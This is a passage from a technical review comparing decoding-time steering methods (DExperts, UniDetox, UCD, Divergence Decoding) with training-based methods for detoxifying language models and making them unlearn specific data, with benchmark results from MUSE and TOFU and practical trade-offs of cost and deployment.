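UniDetox has drawbacks that perplexity does not show. Its text is more predictable than the unsteered model's partly because it is less varied. LLaMA's share of distinct trigrams fell from 0.45 to 0.27 with UniDetox, but only to 0.41 with DExperts. LLaMA's MMLU score also fell by more than five points with UniDetox, compared with two for DExperts. At the low learning rate, UniDetox did hardly better than training on ordinary GPT-2 text, which means that much of its success depends on the learning rate.

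Placing a safety instruction before the prompt reduced OPT's toxicity probability to 0.67, almost as much as DExperts did, but slightly raised it for Falcon and LLaMA. Pei and colleagues had found that a negated request made the same OPT model more toxic, so the effect of an instruction depends heavily on its wording and the model.

### What would the model have said without the data?

A toxicity score can't show whether a method has removed too much, because nobody knows what LLaMA would write if it had never been trained on toxic text. Unlearning research has a better basis for comparison. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, say that unlearning aims to remove specific information from a trained model while leaving its overall performance intact, for example to comply with privacy law or settle a copyright dispute. The material to remove is the forget set, and the rest of the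 training data is the retain set. In an experiment, researchers can also train a model on the retain set alone. A perfect unlearning method would make the original model behave exactly like this retrained one.

*UCD* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson, 2025) applies the DExperts formula to this problem. It steers a large model *P* with two small ones: an anti-expert, *A*<sub>forget</sub>, trained on the forget set, and an expert, *A*<sub>retain</sub>, trained on the retain set.

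They then state when the subtraction gives exactly the retrained model's predictions. For every token *v*, the difference between the small models must be the same multiple *m* of the difference between the large model and its retrained version:

$$\ln A_{\text{forget}}(v) - \ln A_{\text{retain}}(v) = m\,\big(\ln P(v) - \ln P_{\text{retrained}}(v)\big)$$

If so, setting *α* = 1/*m* cancels the unwanted difference and leaves ln *P*<sub>retrained</sub>(*v*).

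Suppose the forget set raised the large model's log probability for a name by 3, while the small models differ by 2 on that name. Then *m* is 2/3, and *α* = 1.5 removes the full 3. But if the small models differ by only 1 on a second name that the large model learned equally well, the same *α* removes only half the effect. Raising *α* to 3 would remove all of it for the second name but push the first far below its proper probability.

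Suriyakumar and colleagues accept that exact proportionality probably won't hold. For instance, a small model may fail to learn a fact that a large one has memorised, which leaves little to subtract. They argue that the method still works approximately if the ratio stays within a narrow range.

The main tests used two 7-billion-parameter models to steer Llama-2-13B. One test used MUSE News, a benchmark of BBC articles that measures whether a model can recite the articles it was meant to forget (the forget set) and answer questions about them. In the table, the row with *α* = 0.01 is close to the original model, and negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a rival method that trains the model to disfavour the forget set.

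| Method | Recitation of forgotten text | Answers about forgotten articles | Answers about retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 21.0 | 38.1 | 46.2 |
| Subtraction, *α* = 0.01 | 57.0 | 44.3 | 42.6 |
| Subtraction, *α* = 1 | 20.5 | 36.4 | 43.9 |
| NPO with training on retained text | 1.0 | 28.8 | 34.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The retrained model in the first row never saw the articles, yet it scores 21 for recitation and 38 on the questions, presumably because some of the text is predictable and some answers can be guessed. NPO has the lowest scores of the usable methods, but they are so far below the retrained model's that they indicate damage rather than better forgetting. Subtraction comes within about two points of the retrained model in each column.

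TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each, includes a question about the name of a writer born in Baku. The retrained model, which has never read about this writer, makes up the name Leyla Qasimova. The steered model gives the same name, while the model trained by gradient ascent repeats the word "story" endlessly.

Suriyakumar and colleagues also steered Llama-2-70B with 13-billion-parameter models. The steered model's forgetting was close to the retrained model's, and it scored about 62% for general usefulness, compared with 45% for the retrained model. They attribute the higher score to contrastive decoding improving text in general, but the difference also means that the steered model isn't reproducing the retrained one.

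The method needs a clean model to serve as the expert, and one isn't always available. Suriyakumar and colleagues therefore tried using a model produced by another unlearning method instead. They report that this still helps, but on MUSE, adding subtraction to NPO in this way lowered the score on retained articles from 34.3 to 28.1 and moved the score on forgotten articles further from the retrained model's.

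### Banning the most suspicious tokens

*Divergence Decoding* (Merchant and Levy, 2026) tests the same subtraction and adds a version based on ranks. At each step, the program ranks the tokens by how much more the anti-expert favours them than the expert does, then rules out the top *k*. The other tokens keep their relative probabilities. The printed formula instead uses the gap between the large model and the expert, but this is probably a misprint, because the text describes both versions as using the difference between the small models.

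In the running example, setting *k* = 1 removes "her", which the anti-expert favours by a factor of three, and leaves "his" with 61.5%, "the" with 36.9% and "xylophone" with 1.5%. The method can't inflate an absurd word's probability the way DExperts does without its nucleus cut. But it bans *k* tokens at every step, even if none of them is bad, so *k* = 2 would also ban "his".

Merchant and Levy used 1-billion-parameter models to steer Llama-3.1-8B on TOFU. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the other three scores, so one low score lowers it sharply.

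| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.01 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Retrained model | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Subtraction, *α* = 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Ranks, *k* = 20 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Steered predictions trained into one model | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| NPO | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.67 |

None of the twelve other methods Merchant and Levy tried scored above 0.67 overall. The rank version has the highest total, but it forgets more than a model that never saw the data, so plain subtraction imitates such a model more closely. They use an example from finance to show why forgetting too much can matter. If people once put the chance of a recession at 20%, a model that has over-forgotten the recession would put it lower, which would spoil a test of a trading strategy. They consider aggressive suppression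 more reasonable for toxic content.

On MUSE, the method led only slightly on questions about the articles and trailed some rivals at preventing word-for-word recitation. Merchant and Levy suggest that the small models' ability to capture meaning helps with complicated questions but helps little against copied text, which a simple filter can catch. Results with trigram models as guides support this explanation. They worked surprisingly well on some MUSE tests, especially for questions that resembled the training text, but failed almost completely on TOFU.

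Subtraction worked best at a lower strength when the guide models were larger. The best *α* was 1.5 for the 1-billion-parameter pair and 1.2 for a 3-billion-parameter pair, which reached almost the same overall score, 0.79. This fits Suriyakumar and colleagues' condition. If the best *α* is roughly 1/*m*, the change in the smaller models is about two thirds of the change in the large model, and the change in the bigger ones is more than four fifths of it.

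Some of what DExperts subtracts may have nothing to do with toxicity, because its expert trains on nine times as many tokens as its anti-expert. Merchant and Levy faced a similar imbalance with TOFU, whose retain set is about nine times as large as its forget set. They trained the anti-expert on both sets and the expert on the retain set alone, because they feared that an anti-expert trained only on the small forget set would differ from the expert mainly in the amount of training.

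Guides normally have to share the large model's vocabulary. Merchant and Levy developed a method for guides that don't. It converts each of the guide's tokens to text, finds matching tokens in the large model's vocabulary and applies the adjustment to them. An adjustment to "abcd", for example, also applies to "abcde". They describe the results as close to those of guides from the same family, but the overall scores on TOFU were only 0.44 to 0.59, compared with 0.78 and 0.85 for same-family guides. NPO, which needs no guides, did better.

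### Training the steered predictions into one model

A developer who doesn't want to run three models can use the steered predictions as a training target. Merchant and Levy use the large model and its two guides as a fixed teacher. They train a copy of the large model, the student, to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on the forget set, with the KL divergence between the teacher's and student's probabilities as the loss. After training, the student runs alone at the large model's original speed.

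On TOFU, this raised the overall score from 0.02 to 0.73, over 90% of the improvement from subtraction itself. The student also withstood a test in which it was repeatedly asked for the forgotten information to see whether any answer would reveal it, and it matched the retrained model.

In this comparison, training works better when its target comes from subtraction. NPO and gradient ascent train a model to avoid certain outputs without specifying what it should predict instead. The teacher provides a full distribution for every next token, so the student learns which words should replace the forgotten ones. Unlikelihood training on toxic sentences also lacks a replacement target. Steered predictions could in principle provide one, but Merchant and Levy didn't test toxicity.

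Distillation, as this kind of training is called, pays only if people use the model enough. Merchant and Levy estimate the number of tokens *I* that a model must process before distillation becomes cheaper than steering:

$$I \approx \frac{3N e d}{2n} + e d$$

Here *N* is the size of the large model, *n* the size of each guide, *d* the number of tokens in the forget set and *e* the number of passes over it. For a 70-billion-parameter model, 1-billion-parameter guides and ten passes over a million tokens, the formula gives about 1.06 billion tokens. A popular service would soon exceed that, but a one-off research project might not.

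### Why insults may be harder to forget

Merchant and Levy propose that their method could also reduce toxicity, but its success at making a model forget the invented authors in the TOFU benchmark is weak evidence that it would. TOFU's forget set lists everything the model should not know, but there is no such list for toxicity, which can consist of ordinary words and depends on who is reading.

The design of the unlearning tests also favours subtraction. On TOFU, the large model and its guides learn the same facts from the same short fine-tuning, so the difference between the guides has a good chance of matching the difference in the large model. But a base model picks up abuse from across the web during pretraining, while DExperts' guides learn it from comments on news sites, so the two differences are much less likely to be proportional.

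Questions about a forgotten author are also easy to tell apart from other questions. On most other subjects, the two guides should make roughly similar predictions, and subtracting one from the other changes little. But insults can appear in a conversation about anything, so the guides have to distinguish good continuations from bad ones in every kind of text.

Imitating a model retrained without toxic text may also be the wrong goal. Maini and colleagues found that a model pretrained only on the safest text complied with harmful requests more often.

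Merchant and Levy did test one broader category, in images. They randomly divided dog breeds into a forget set and a retain set and steered an image generator away from the forget set. At *α* = 1, the share of images showing the requested breed fell from 97% to 20% for forgotten breeds and stayed at 96% for retained breeds. But an AI judge comparing the quality of steered and unsteered images of forgotten breeds chose the steered ones only 38% of the time. The generator also received the breed's name each time, and toxic text comes with no such label.

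### Choosing between them in practice

The choice often depends less on scores than on who controls the model and how people will use it.

| Condition | Subtraction during generation | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Adjustable for each request | Fixed once training ends |
| Undoing it | Switch off the guides | Restore the old weights |
| Access required | Next-token probabilities | The weights and enough hardware to train them |
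| Vocabulary | Guides should share the base model's | Any, if the method trains on text |
| Extra cost per token | Two more models to run | None |
| After release of the weights | No protection without the guides | Protection until further training removes it |

A method with adjustable strength still needs tuning for each model. Lu and colleagues found that DExperts at a strength of 1.8 raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity to 69 but OPT's only to 26. Reversed task vectors were even less predictable, and at a strength of 0.14 they gave a perplexity of 26 for OPT, 73 for LLaMA and 276 for Falcon. UniDetox's settings carried over from GPT-2 without new tuning, which is one of its advantages.

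Limited hardware can make training impossible. The 530-billion-parameter model in Wang and colleagues' study needed 16 graphics cards to generate text but 280 for the backward pass, which ordinary training also requires. For Llama-2-70B, Suriyakumar and colleagues trained their guides on two modest cards, while NPO ran out of memory on eight of the largest. But subtraction needs more hardware during generation. Running the three models together took four large cards, compared with one for a model changed by training.

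Two guides with *n* parameters each increase the computation of a base model with *N* parameters by a fraction of about 2*n*/*N*. With a 70-billion base model, that is about 3% for 1-billion guides and 37% for the 13-billion guides that Suriyakumar and colleagues used. Merchant and Levy found that the delay for the user was usually below 0.1% when the guides ran at the same time on separate processors. Without such a set-up, generation can take much longer than the formula implies. For DExperts' small pair with GPT-2 Large, the formula gives an increase of 32%, but Liu and colleagues measured a doubling of the time.

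Anyone who downloads a base model can run it without its guides, so subtraction protects only a service whose operator controls the program that runs the model. Lizzo and Heck note that such methods leave the original parameters intact and may not guarantee that information is completely removed, especially when people try to extract it. Suriyakumar and colleagues caution against presenting their method as permanent deletion. A developer who plans to publish the weights therefore has to change them, by distillation or another kind of training, and test whether the change survives fine-tuning.
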